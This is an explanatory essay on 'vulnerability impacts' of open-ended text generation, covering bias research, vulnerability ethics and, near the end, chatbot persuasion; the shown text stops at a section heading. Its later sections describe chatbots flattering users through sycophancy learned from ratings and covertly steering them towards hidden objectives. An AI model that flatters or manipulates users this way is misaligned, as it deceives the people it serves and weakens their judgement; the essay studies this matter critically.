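# Vulnerability impacts of open-ended text generation: how privacy leaks, misinformation and radicalising text lead to stereotyping and lost opportunities

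## Open-ended text generation and two familiar kinds of harm

Language models are computer programs that draft emails, answer questions, finish half-typed sentences and carry on conversations. The text they produce can harm social groups, such as women, Muslims or speakers of a minority dialect. Since 2017, researchers have mostly sorted that harm into two kinds. Representational harm is the unfair portrayal of a group, for example by stereotyping it. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities, such as jobs, credit or education.

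### How a language model writes

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The user supplies an opening text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The new text generated this way is called the completion. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a different completion every time.

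A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw sticks to the likeliest tokens. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, and at temperature 1 they have probabilities of 80% and 20%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 94% to 6%. At temperature 2 it becomes 67% to 33%. Close to zero, the likeliest token wins practically every time. Developers can also cut off the unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the $k$ most probable ones (top-$k$ sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold (nucleus sampling).

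The scores come from training. In the main stage, pretraining, developers feed the model snippets from an enormous text collection and have it predict the next word. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that to predict well, a model must learn typical associations between words as well as grammar, and that the collections are far too big for anyone to curate these associations by hand. The filtered training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was more than 570 gigabytes. If web pages mostly mention a group in stories about crime, words about crime become likely after the group's name.

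Most models that the public uses have also been trained on human ratings. People judge sample answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more probable. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own chatbots, found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after this later training than before it, across four models and a set of tasks. In one example, the researchers asked a model "What is 44:4", with either Melissa or Anthony as the user's name. Before the later training, the answer to Melissa was about adults and infants, and the answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, the model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

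### Continuing a text and transforming one

*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on bias in machine-written text, divides text generation tasks into two classes. Some tasks transform an existing text, such as translating it or rewriting a sentence in gender-neutral English. Others continue a text, as when autocomplete finishes a sentence or a chatbot answers a message. This second class is called open-ended or open-domain generation, and it is much harder to check for bias.

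One reason is that open-ended generation has no right answer to compare with. Anyone who reads both Arabic and Hebrew can tell when a translation between them is wrong, and researchers routinely score translation systems against human translations. But nobody can say what the correct ending of "The woman worked as" is. Researchers instead generate many completions that mention one group and many that mention another, then compare them using a second program that scores how positive the text is, or how much regard it shows for the person described. These scores are only proxies for harm, and they can mislead. When Sheng and colleagues tested three older models, the ways of choosing tokens that produced the most repetitive text also scored as the least biased on several measures, so part of the apparent fairness may just result from the repetition.

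Users' requests also cover a wide range of topics. Eloundou and colleagues sorted real requests to ChatGPT into 66 common tasks, which covered only about a third of the requests. Small changes in wording matter too. When one user asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", an abbreviation that can refer to a field of education or a field of engineering, the mix of answers varied with the user's name. Replacing "5" with "some" removed the difference. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the answer pairs overall, but they were concentrated in tasks where the model had the most freedom. For story writing, the rate in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

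A chatbot's output usually reaches the user without an editor checking it first. Sheng and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot whose answers turn negative whenever the topic is a certain ethnic group. Students from that group will probably stop using it and lose the help with learning that other students still get.

### Representational and allocational harm

The distinction between allocational and representational harm comes from a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Language researchers most often use the version in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). An automated system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources (such as credit) or opportunities (such as jobs) unfairly among social groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably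 than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

The two kinds of harm can be connected. In a 2017 keynote to machine-learning researchers, covered in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searching the web for a name common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements are a representational harm because they tie Black people to crime. They could also lead to an allocational harm if an employer looks up an applicant, sees them and hires somebody else.

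Researchers who study bias in language systems have mostly assumed that this second step happens. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 named allocational harm as a motive for the work, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), reviewed tests for harmful output from language models and found none that directly measured who lost resources or opportunities. The division between representational and allocational harm is still in use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a category for quality of service and describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias, which is a much stronger claim than Crawford's that one can lead to the other.

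There is also some disagreement about whether representational harm is the sentence itself or its effect on people. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. On their account, a system stereotypes when it presents the members of a group as all alike and unlike everyone else, and treats some trait as the mark of a real member. The harm is the effect of this act, which is to entrench an unjust ranking of groups. They hold that this effect begins as soon as the system produces the text, while readers' beliefs may change later or not at all. Counting stereotyped sentences does not measure those later changes, so they need separate evidence.

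The best-known example of representational harm in generated text dates from January 2021. Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained violent words or phrases such as "shooting" and "killing". With Christians in the prompt, the figure was around 15%. They ran the model at temperature 1 and cut off no unlikely tokens, so the 66 is an estimate of what the model had learned, though with only 100 draws it could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The weapons and settings kept changing, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating a few memorised headlines. It produced violence even when the prompt had the two men going to a mosque "to worship peacefully". Putting a flattering sentence before the prompt helped most. With the six most effective adjectives, the violent share fell to 20%, but the adjectives also changed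 what the stories were about. After "Muslims are luxurious", for example, they tended to be about money.

The figure of 66% may overstate how often GPT-3 portrayed Muslims as violent, because Abid and colleagues counted keywords, and a story in which a stranger shoots the two Muslims contains the same keywords as one in which they shoot a stranger. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that when raters read the violent completions of a later version of the model, the characters from the prompt were not the perpetrators in 27% of them. However, the harm that Abid and colleagues identified lies in the pattern across stories rather than in any single story, and miscounting of that size would not close the gap between Muslims and Christians unless it fell almost entirely on the stories about Muslims.

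InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI retrained on human ratings, produced fewer of these completions. The same kind of prompt led to violent completions about 3% of the time for Muslims and never for Christians or Hindus. The improvement was shallow, however. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) replaced the word "Muslim" with made-up full names typical of Muslims, and violent completions became several times more frequent. They also found that ChatGPT, released later, associated the word "Muslim" with violence far more strongly than InstructGPT did, though less strongly than the original GPT-3.

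More recent results are mixed. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites studies from as late as 2025 that still find models associating Islam with violence. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 current models for thoughts on converting from one religion to another. Every model encouraged some conversions more than the reverse, but atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses fared worst on average. The researchers decline to call this bias, partly because some religions do not accept converts. Models newer than GPT-3 therefore still treat religions unevenly, and which group fares worst depends on the model and the question.

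Sheng and colleagues illustrate allocational harm with an arrest. On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, with a coffee and a cigarette. He wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Magid (2017) recounts in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the Arabic phrases for the greeting and the threat differ by a single letter, and that attackers had used bulldozers before. Police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement before any officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post, and released him after questioning revealed the mistake.

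The arrest is a slightly awkward example of allocational harm. It is not obviously a matter of distributing resources, though Crawford counted unequal pre-trial detention as allocational, and people can lose their liberty unfairly. One case is also not enough to show that translation errors harm Arabic speakers more than they harm others. And the case comes from translation, where there was a correct answer that an Arabic-speaking officer could have supplied. Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that researchers at the time knew little about the allocational effects of generated text, and they offered no documented case from open-ended generation.

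### People described, people writing, people reading

The two examples also differ in how the harmed people relate to the text. GPT-3's stories describe Muslims, and can harm them even if no Muslim ever reads the stories. The construction worker was the writer, and he was harmed when somebody else read words that Facebook's software had wrongly attributed to him.

In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) develop this distinction for gender, separating bias in speaking about someone, to someone and as someone. In "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", John is the person addressed and Jane is the speaker, and a program looking for gendered language should distinguish them. A classifier they trained on text about men and women was right 70% of the time on new text of that sort, but only 44% of the time when identifying the gender of the person addressed, which is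 worse than chance. A tool that detects bias against the people in a text may therefore be nearly useless for detecting bias against its readers.

Sheng and colleagues extended the distinction to social groups in general. Researchers study bias against writers by, for instance, giving a model prompts in African American English and in a dialect closer to that of white Americans, then comparing how positive the completions are. Eloundou and colleagues studied bias against readers by changing the user's name while keeping the request the same. One person can also hold two positions at once, or one text can affect several people. If a woman asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for a colleague, for example, she is the reader and the colleague is the person described, and the chatbot could be unfair to either of them.

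Most research has studied harm to the people a text describes. Of the 17 tests that Rauh and colleagues catalogued, 14 measured harm to these people and only four measured harm to readers, with some tests counted under both. The reason is largely practical. The group's name and the insult both appear in the text, but a researcher scoring a completion usually doesn't know who will read it. Yet readers act on what a chatbot tells them, and a text can harm them without mentioning any group. In 2021 Sheng and colleagues proposed a third kind of negative impact, the vulnerability impact, in which generated text leaves a group more open to manipulation and harm.

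## What a vulnerability impact is

Sheng and colleagues define the vulnerability impact in a single paragraph. They write that open-ended generation can "amplify a group's vulnerability to manipulation and harm". They call this an intermediate impact because it makes the group more susceptible to representational and allocational harm later. Their examples are leaked personal data, misinformation and radicalising views. Misinformation could lead people to act in ways that attach a stereotype to a group, and people could lose opportunities if somebody misuses their leaked data. They give no separate example of what radicalising text leads to.

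It also reports no experiment. Sheng and colleagues claim only that these kinds of text "could" have such effects, and they name a separate category because it might help people recognise other negative impacts. The definition is a hypothesis about causes, and it is easier to test once its steps are separated.

### The definition as an argument

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Language models sometimes produce text that contains personal data, falsehoods or radicalising views.
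2. Such text makes a social group more susceptible to manipulation and harm.
3. When a group is more susceptible, other people are more likely to stereotype it, or its members are more likely to lose opportunities.

Open-ended generation can therefore lead to stereotyping and lost opportunities even when the text contains no insults and no employer or bank uses the model to make decisions.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To find out what models write, a researcher can generate a lot of text and count the leaks and falsehoods. The prompts should resemble ordinary use, because a phone number that appears only after thousands of specially designed prompts is a different risk from one that appears in an everyday chat. To show that the text makes people more susceptible, the researcher has to give it to one group but not to an otherwise similar group, then expose both to the same hazard,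 such as a fraudulent email. Linking susceptibility to lost opportunities means following people for long enough to see who gets the job or the loan, which is slow and expensive.

Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a model could leak thousands of addresses that nobody ever looks at. The effect can also shrink at every step. In a hypothetical case where one reader in ten believes a falsehood about a group, and one believer in a hundred acts on it, a thousand readers would produce one harmful act. At that rate, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause many harmful acts, but an experiment with a few hundred participants would probably miss the effect.

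Sheng and colleagues introduce vulnerability impacts as a result of bias, by which they mean a skew that has undesirable effects. This also rests on an unstated premise about inequality, because a leak need not be skewed. A model that leaked everyone's phone number at the same rate would make everyone easier to defraud, but the gap between groups could stay the same. For the result to be unfair between groups, either the text has to reach or concern one group more than others (because the model is less accurate in that group's language, say), or the same text has to hurt that group more, perhaps because its members have less money to fall back on. Without some such difference, the text may do plenty of harm, but that harm has little to do with bias.

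### Which group becomes vulnerable

The phrase "a group's vulnerability" could refer to the group that reads the text or the group the text is about. Sheng and colleagues don't specify which, and their example of misinformation fits both.

If a chatbot wrongly tells recent immigrants that they don't have to file a tax return, they may not file, and officials may conclude that immigrants dodge taxes. If it instead wrongly tells landlords that immigrants rarely pay their rent, the landlords may turn immigrants away. In both cases immigrants end up worse off because someone acted on misinformation, but in the second case the immigrants may never see the false claim.

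To test the tax story, a researcher would recruit immigrants and check whether the chatbot changed their beliefs, but to test the landlord story, the researcher would recruit landlords. It may seem odd to say that the immigrants in the landlord story became more susceptible, since nothing about them changed.

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) summarises the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of vulnerability as a relation, in which a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats to their interests. On this account, the immigrants did become more vulnerable to landlords with respect to housing. A complete claim about a vulnerability impact therefore has to specify both the agents and the threats, which "the text made immigrants more vulnerable" does not.

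Leaked data doesn't fit either reading well. A person whose phone number appears in a completion is, in a sense, the person described. But the number appears because their data was in the training text, and somebody could harm them without knowing which social groups they belong to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls such people data subjects and notes that many of them don't know developers have used their data. It distinguishes them from end users and from indirect stakeholders, such as the patients of a doctor who takes clinical notes with a model.

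The readers and the people described can also be the same. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) calls for research on what happens when people from marginalised groups read generated stories that portray their own group badly, especially how this changes their behaviour. Such a story is already a representational harm. It would also have a vulnerability impact if it weakened a reader's confidence in their own judgement and so made them easier to manipulate.

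### Exposure and susceptibility

In ordinary speech, "vulnerable" covers both how often a hazard reaches people and how likely it is to harm them when it does. Rogers and colleagues write that people differ in both their exposure to risk and the resources they have to counter it. Susceptibility is only the likelihood of harm once a hazard reaches them.

In an invented example, scammers reach 1,000 people in a group of 10,000, and 2% of the attempts succeed, so there are 20 victims. Then a language model leaks personal details about members of the group. Scammers now reach 2,000 people, and 5% of the attempts succeed because the scammers know more about each target. The number of victims rises to 100, which is 80 more than before.

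| | 2% of attempts succeed | 5% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers reach 1,000 people | 20 victims | 50 victims |
| Scammers reach 2,000 people | 40 victims | 100 victims |

If only exposure had risen, there would have been 40 victims, a rise of 20. If only susceptibility had risen, there would have been 50, a rise of 30. That accounts for 50 of the 80 extra victims. The other 30 exist only because the two changes happened together: they are the extra 3% of successes among the extra 1,000 people. With $N$ for the number of people reached and $s$ for the share of attempts that succeed, the whole rise is

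$$\Delta V = \underbrace{\Delta N \cdot s_0}_{20} + \underbrace{N_0 \cdot \Delta s}_{30} + \underbrace{\Delta N \cdot \Delta s}_{30}$$

where $N_0$ and $s_0$ are the values before the leak. Nobody can say that exposure "really" caused a certain share of the last 30. Depending on where they go, exposure accounts for anything from 20 to 50 of the new victims and susceptibility for anything from 30 to 60. An even split gives 35 and 45.

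The table is more useful than any such split to someone trying to help the group. A phone company that blocked all the extra attempts would cut the number of victims to 50. A warning campaign that brought the success rate back to 2% would cut it to 40, and doing both would return it to 20. Knowing only that victims had risen fivefold would not help anyone decide which of these to try first.

In this example, the success rate rose because the scammers' messages got better, and the targets' judgement may not have changed. Whether the targets became more susceptible depends on how we define the hazard. They did if it is an attempted fraud, but not if it is one particular message. The broader definition suits leaks better because a leak changes how much power a stranger has over someone, which is vulnerability in Goodin's sense. However, it groups together attempts that differ before and after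 the leak, so we learn less about the targets from comparing them.

Survey data on vulnerability often merges people's exposure to hazards with their ability to cope. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, and vulnerability meant who is exposed to a risk and how badly. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable and put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. But the rating doesn't show whether the public meets more hazards than other people or copes worse with the same ones, or isolate any contribution from generated text.

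### Susceptibility that text creates and susceptibility that was already there

Sheng and colleagues claim that generated text makes a group more susceptible, which leads to harm. Statisticians would call susceptibility a mediator here, meaning a step through which a cause has its effect. This claim is easily confused with another, that the same text does more harm to people who were already susceptible. In that case susceptibility is a moderator, an existing condition that changes the size of an effect.

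In symbols, let $T$ be 1 for people who read the text and 0 for people who don't, let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be their susceptibility before and after, and let $H$ be the harm they suffer. In the simplest mediator model,

$$S_1 = S_0 + aT, \qquad H = bS_1 + cT$$

so the text does harm of size $ab$ by raising susceptibility, plus harm of size $c$ in other ways. A vulnerability impact requires $a$ and $b$ both to be above zero. In the simplest moderator model,

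$$H = cT + dS_0 + e\,(T \times S_0)$$

and what matters is $e$, the extra harm that the text does to people who were susceptible to begin with. Here the text can be dangerous to them without making anyone more susceptible than before.

An experiment measures a moderator when it compares how strongly the same text affects lonely and sociable readers, or older and younger ones. Its results may be a good reason to protect lonely readers, but they don't show that the text made anyone lonelier or easier to fool. Even specialists confuse mediators with moderators. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) describe stereotyping as "strongly mediated by the vulnerability of the group", but they seem to mean a standing difference between dominant and non-dominant groups, which would make vulnerability a moderator.

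A study could separate the two. Researchers would recruit a few thousand adults and first send them harmless test scams to measure how susceptible each person already is. They would then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that gives either accurate or misleading answers about how banks contact their customers. A month later, they would send a random half of each group the same new test scam and record who hands over their details. Each participant would have some money in a study account, which they could lose by falling for the scam or by acting on the chatbot's bad advice.

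If the misleading text raises susceptibility, more of the people who read it will fall for the new scam, for instance 5% compared with 2% of the other chatbot's users. If existing susceptibility is only a moderator, the people who did badly on the early test scams will lose more money by following the misleading advice, but a month later the users of both chatbots will be equally likely to fall for the new scam. Both could be true if the text raises susceptibility mainly in people who were already susceptible. The participants who never receive the new scam show how much money people lose from the misleading text alone. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 5%, the researchers would need about 600 people in each of the two groups that receive the scam, and considerably more to see whether the difference varies between social groups.

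In a cheaper design, people would read the text and fill in a questionnaire about how trusting they feel, and researchers would later check whether the more trusting people had come to more harm. This would give much weaker evidence, because trusting people may also be poorer, busier or less experienced with computers, and any of these could explain the harm. Sending the new scam to a random half of the participants partly avoids this problem, because the researchers decide who is exposed to the hazard.

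Even the better study would not prove the full claim. It would measure one kind of fraud over one month, and the researchers would have to correct the misleading answers afterwards and could not let anyone lose a real job. Showing that susceptibility leads to stereotyping or lost opportunities would still require data from outside the laboratory.

### "Everyone is vulnerable"

Bioethicists have argued about vulnerability for decades, mostly in medical research. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American research ethics, listed some vulnerable groups, including racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions. Others added to the list until it covered nearly everyone. Rogers and colleagues recount that critics then objected that a word that applies to everyone can't be used to decide who needs help. The same objection applies to vulnerability impacts.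 Anyone can fall for a scam or believe a falsehood, so it is not obvious what calling a group vulnerable adds.

Rogers and colleagues accept that everyone is vulnerable, since everyone has a body, has needs and depends on other people, but they add that some people are "more than ordinarily" vulnerable. They sort the sources of vulnerability into three overlapping kinds, which Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) develop further in *Vulnerability*. Inherent vulnerability, such as to hunger or illness, comes with being human but varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood that destroys a family's home leaves them vulnerable for a few weeks if they are insured and live in a rich country, and possibly for good if they are poor and the state doesn't help. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, injustice or help that makes things worse.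 For example, a person with a cognitive disability needs care, and that need exposes them to abuse by a carer.

Generated text would mostly create situational vulnerability. A privacy leak, for example, changes a person's circumstances. But the vulnerability can also be pathogenic, if the text that causes it was supposed to help. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots that are meant to comfort lonely people but deepen their dependence, or that try to validate a user's feelings but affirm a delusion. They find "pathogenic" a more precise word for such failures than "bias" or "misinformation", because it means that the attempt to help created the new vulnerability.

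This mostly answers the complaint. A vulnerability impact is a change in vulnerability, and everyone can be vulnerable to fraud while a leak makes one group much more so. The category is still very broad, though, because almost any bad text makes somebody more susceptible to something. Even a wrong train time makes a passenger more likely to miss an interview. To keep the category from including every error a model makes, a claim should state which hazard the group is now more susceptible to, compared with whom, and what stereotyping or loss of opportunity is supposed to follow. A claim that states none of these cannot be tested.

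The philosophers also disagree about whether the cause of vulnerability matters. Goodin argues that if one person's interests depend on what another does, the other has a duty to protect them, whoever caused the situation. Following the philosopher Eva Kittay, Rogers and colleagues object that how someone became vulnerable affects who should bear responsibility and what kind of response is appropriate. Suppose a model leaks a customer's details and scammers use them. Goodin's view implies that the customer's bank may owe them as much as the developer does, because the bank can stop the payments. For Rogers and colleagues, the developer owes something extra for having caused the leak. Someone who agrees with Goodin has less reason to want a separate category for vulnerability that text causes.

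### Groups, labels and layers

Calling a group vulnerable can itself do harm. A report that describes older people as easy to fool repeats a stereotype, and a company could use the description to justify keeping them off a useful service. The definition by Sheng and colleagues has this problem because it is about groups.

Luna (2014), in *'Vulnerability', an Interesting Concept for Public Health*, argues against labelling entire populations and proposes looking for layers of vulnerability instead, an approach with the slogan "layers, not labels". The examples are of older people in middle-income Latin American countries, who can have several layers at once. An older man might have a small pension and live alone, while his neighbour of the same age has a good income and failing eyesight. They need different things, and "vulnerable older person" describes neither well. Luna (2019), in *Revisiting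 vulnerability*, adds the idea of a cascade, in which one layer sets off others. This is close to what Sheng and colleagues mean by an intermediate impact, as when a leak leads to a fraud, the fraud to a debt, and the debt to a landlord's refusal.

Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of chatbot rules that single out groups such as children and older adults for stricter treatment. They think such rules fail in three ways. First, a list of vulnerable groups is never complete, and its entries overlap. They give the example of a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. It is unclear which group's rule should apply, and applying the strictest one would put the most restrictions on the people with the most needs. Second, a list treats vulnerability as permanent, although someone can become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis. Third, a list stigmatises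 people, because a label meant as a reminder to take care becomes a judgment of who they are.

Xu and colleagues propose assessing the situation instead. A vulnerability situation combines the user's condition, the topic, the emerging pattern of the conversations, and the product's design, such as whether it remembers earlier chats. Together, these make a response more likely to "cause serious harm or generate new vulnerability". The phrase covers both roles of susceptibility, which can make a response more harmful and can also result from one. Xu and colleagues also want the system to let each assessment expire, so that a user labelled in one conversation does not keep that label in the next.

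Xu and colleagues still see a use for groups. The most serious risk to children may be that thousands of ordinary conversations shape what they expect from relationships. No single conversation would reveal this, so age would be the only warning available. Xu and colleagues write that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." They are proposing how chatbots should respond, and they don't report an experiment showing that a model can recognise the situations reliably.

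This seems like the right compromise for research on vulnerability impacts. Finding out whether leaks or falsehoods hurt some groups more than others requires comparing groups, but finding a difference doesn't explain it. If older people lose more money to scams after a leak, it may be because they have more savings, are at home to answer the phone, or have details that are easier to find, none of which means that they are gullible.

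Studying a group to protect it can also harm it. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) begin *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* with a journalist who asked one of them to count how often children appear in families' money-making YouTube videos, in support of stricter rules. The job would have meant running face recognition and emotion detection on the children, and building a dataset that made them easier to find. The researchers call this the protection paradox. Testing whether a model leaks more about one ethnic group than another raises a similar problem, because someone first has to compile a list of real people with their ethnicity and private details.

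### Is it a separate kind of harm?

Most other taxonomies, including the widely used *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, have no intermediate category. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, describes a revised version of that taxonomy with six areas of risk, including misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, and damage to human autonomy. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), a proposal for documenting a model's risks, lists privacy violations among the harms to relationships between people. If a leak and a falsehood are already harms, adding a further harm for what they lead to may seem redundant.

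The objection is partly right. "Vulnerability impact" does not name a new kind of bad text, and someone who tallied a leak, the resulting vulnerability and the resulting lost job as separate harms would count one misfortune three times. It is also not the only harm that can lead to others, since stereotyping can lead to lost opportunities.

The category gives developers a reason to keep looking after they find a leak. Suppose a developer finds that a model leaks the phone numbers of two groups equally often. If the leak itself counts as the harm, the two groups are harmed equally. But if members of one group are undocumented migrants who could be deported, or women hiding from violent former partners, the same leak may harm them far more. The developer would find this out only by asking what the leak makes possible. So it makes more sense to think of a vulnerability impact as a stage in a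 chain of causes than as a third kind of harm alongside the other two, and Sheng and colleagues' own word "intermediate" fits this reading.

Later researchers, including those who proposed the category, have hardly used it. Within months of the survey, Dev and colleagues, who include three of its four authors, mentioned the category in a footnote. They sorted 43 existing measures of bias using a framework of five other harms: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poor quality of service. Rauh and colleagues also have a third category, but it concerns whether a model performs equally well for different groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, returned to representational and allocational harms only. The 2025 taxonomy by Corvi and colleagues, who include Sheng, covers only representational harms. *Reflections and New Directions for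 Human-Centered Large Language Models* has a third category, but it is again quality of service.

One likely reason unequal quality caught on and vulnerability didn't is that unequal quality is easier to measure. Dev and colleagues wanted to match harms to existing measures, which score a model's output on a dataset. A program can compare how accurately a model answers two groups of users, but scoring a piece of text can't show whether its readers are easier to defraud a month later. This difficulty is not evidence that vulnerability impacts are rare.

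### Three borderline cases

Suppose a model reveals a woman's phone number to a stranger who doesn't notice it, and nobody ever calls her. Mackenzie and colleagues distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is actual and calls for action now. For instance, all fertile women are dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on things like her health and her access to care. The leaked number makes the woman dispositionally vulnerable, provided that someone who might misuse it has a realistic chance of getting it. If the model would give the number to anyone who asked, her risk has gone up even if nobody ever misuses it, but if the number appeared once and nobody kept a copy, her risk has barely changed. She suffers no allocational harm in either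 case. One leaked number also isn't enough to show a vulnerability impact on a group, which would need a pattern, such as more leaks about its members or worse consequences when leaks happen.

A falsehood that nobody believes is a simpler case. Suppose a chatbot writes that members of some religion poison wells, and every reader dismisses it. Nobody's beliefs or actions change, so the group is no more susceptible than before and there is no vulnerability impact. The text may well still cause a representational harm. For Corvi and colleagues, that harm would be a real-world effect of the text, not the text itself. But the effect need not be a false belief, since the story can hurt a member of the religion who doesn't believe it. Disbelief has to be complete to rule out a vulnerability impact. An employer who thinks the story is absurd might still turn an applicant away for fear that customers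 believe it.

The hardest case is a fraudster who uses a language model to write to older people. Losing one's savings is a serious harm, and if such fraud mainly affects older people, it could count as an unfair loss of resources. But a letter that asks for money is the fraud itself. It exploits whatever susceptibility its readers already have, which is closer to what the European Union's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers, and taxonomies with a category for malicious use would classify it as that. It isn't an intermediate impact, because it doesn't leave readers more open to some later harm. But if the model writes friendly letters for two months before anyone mentions money, those letters make the reader more susceptible to the request that follows, so they have a vulnerability impact in the full sense. The fraudster in this case chose targets by age, which is the kind of label that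 Luna warns against, and a lonely man of 45 might have been easier to deceive.

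## How generated text can make people easier to manipulate

A fraudster's friendly letters work because the reader comes to trust the writer before being asked for money. A chatbot could build the same trust without a fraudster behind it, because its developers trained it to please. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that a conversation with a language model can change people's minds. It is much less certain that the conversation also leaves them easier to manipulate afterwards, which a vulnerability impact requires.

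### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Deception leads someone to believe something false. Manipulation exploits a weakness in someone's judgement, such as fear, loneliness or a habit of deferring to whoever sounds sure. Manipulators often deceive, but they don't have to. A chatbot that tells a grieving widow one true story after another about people who died alone, until she buys a funeral plan, has manipulated her without lying.

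Hidden motives make it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Suppose an energy company runs a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against a carbon tax, and the chatbot uses only accurate facts. By Simon's description this is persuasion, since users can check the facts. But *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. By that definition, the chatbot manipulates people even if all its facts are accurate.

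In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on British political issues, a chatbot persuaded participants less if they first saw a card disclosing its aim and exact instructions. A simple label made little difference. This suggests that part of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was trying to do, which is a reason to call the energy company's chatbot at least partly manipulative. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some participants may have dismissed good arguments once they knew the motive behind them.

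### Sycophancy learned from human ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they are right. Human ratings can teach it, because some raters give better marks to answers that match their own opinions. Training on these ratings then makes the model more likely to agree with users in general, including those who are badly mistaken. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that ratings contribute to it. It is still unclear how much of it the models had already picked up in pretraining.

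*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation. Users also trusted these chatbots more and preferred them.

Sycophantic chatbots could make people easier to manipulate by replacing friends who would question their beliefs. Someone who suspects their colleagues of plotting against them might tell a friend, who would ask for evidence. A sycophantic chatbot would call the suspicion understandable. If the person then takes their next suspicion to the chatbot instead of the friend, nobody will question it. However, this argument assumes that people give up their friends' advice, and a preference for flattery doesn't show that they do.

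### Personalisation from remembered details

Some chatbots keep details from earlier conversations, such as a user's job, illness or divorce, and add them to the prompt when the user returns. The model can then tailor its arguments to that person. A user who mentioned money worries might read that a policy will raise their bills, while another user reads that it will help their children.

There is surprisingly little evidence that this works in politics. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI, and all changed people's attitudes. But neither tailoring the message to the reader nor letting the reader talk with the AI did much better than a single generic message. The result for tailoring may hold up better than the one for conversation, because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message from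 the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The details a model remembers about users may reveal which of them will respond to a bad argument, even if those details don't help the model find a better one.

### Trust built over many conversations

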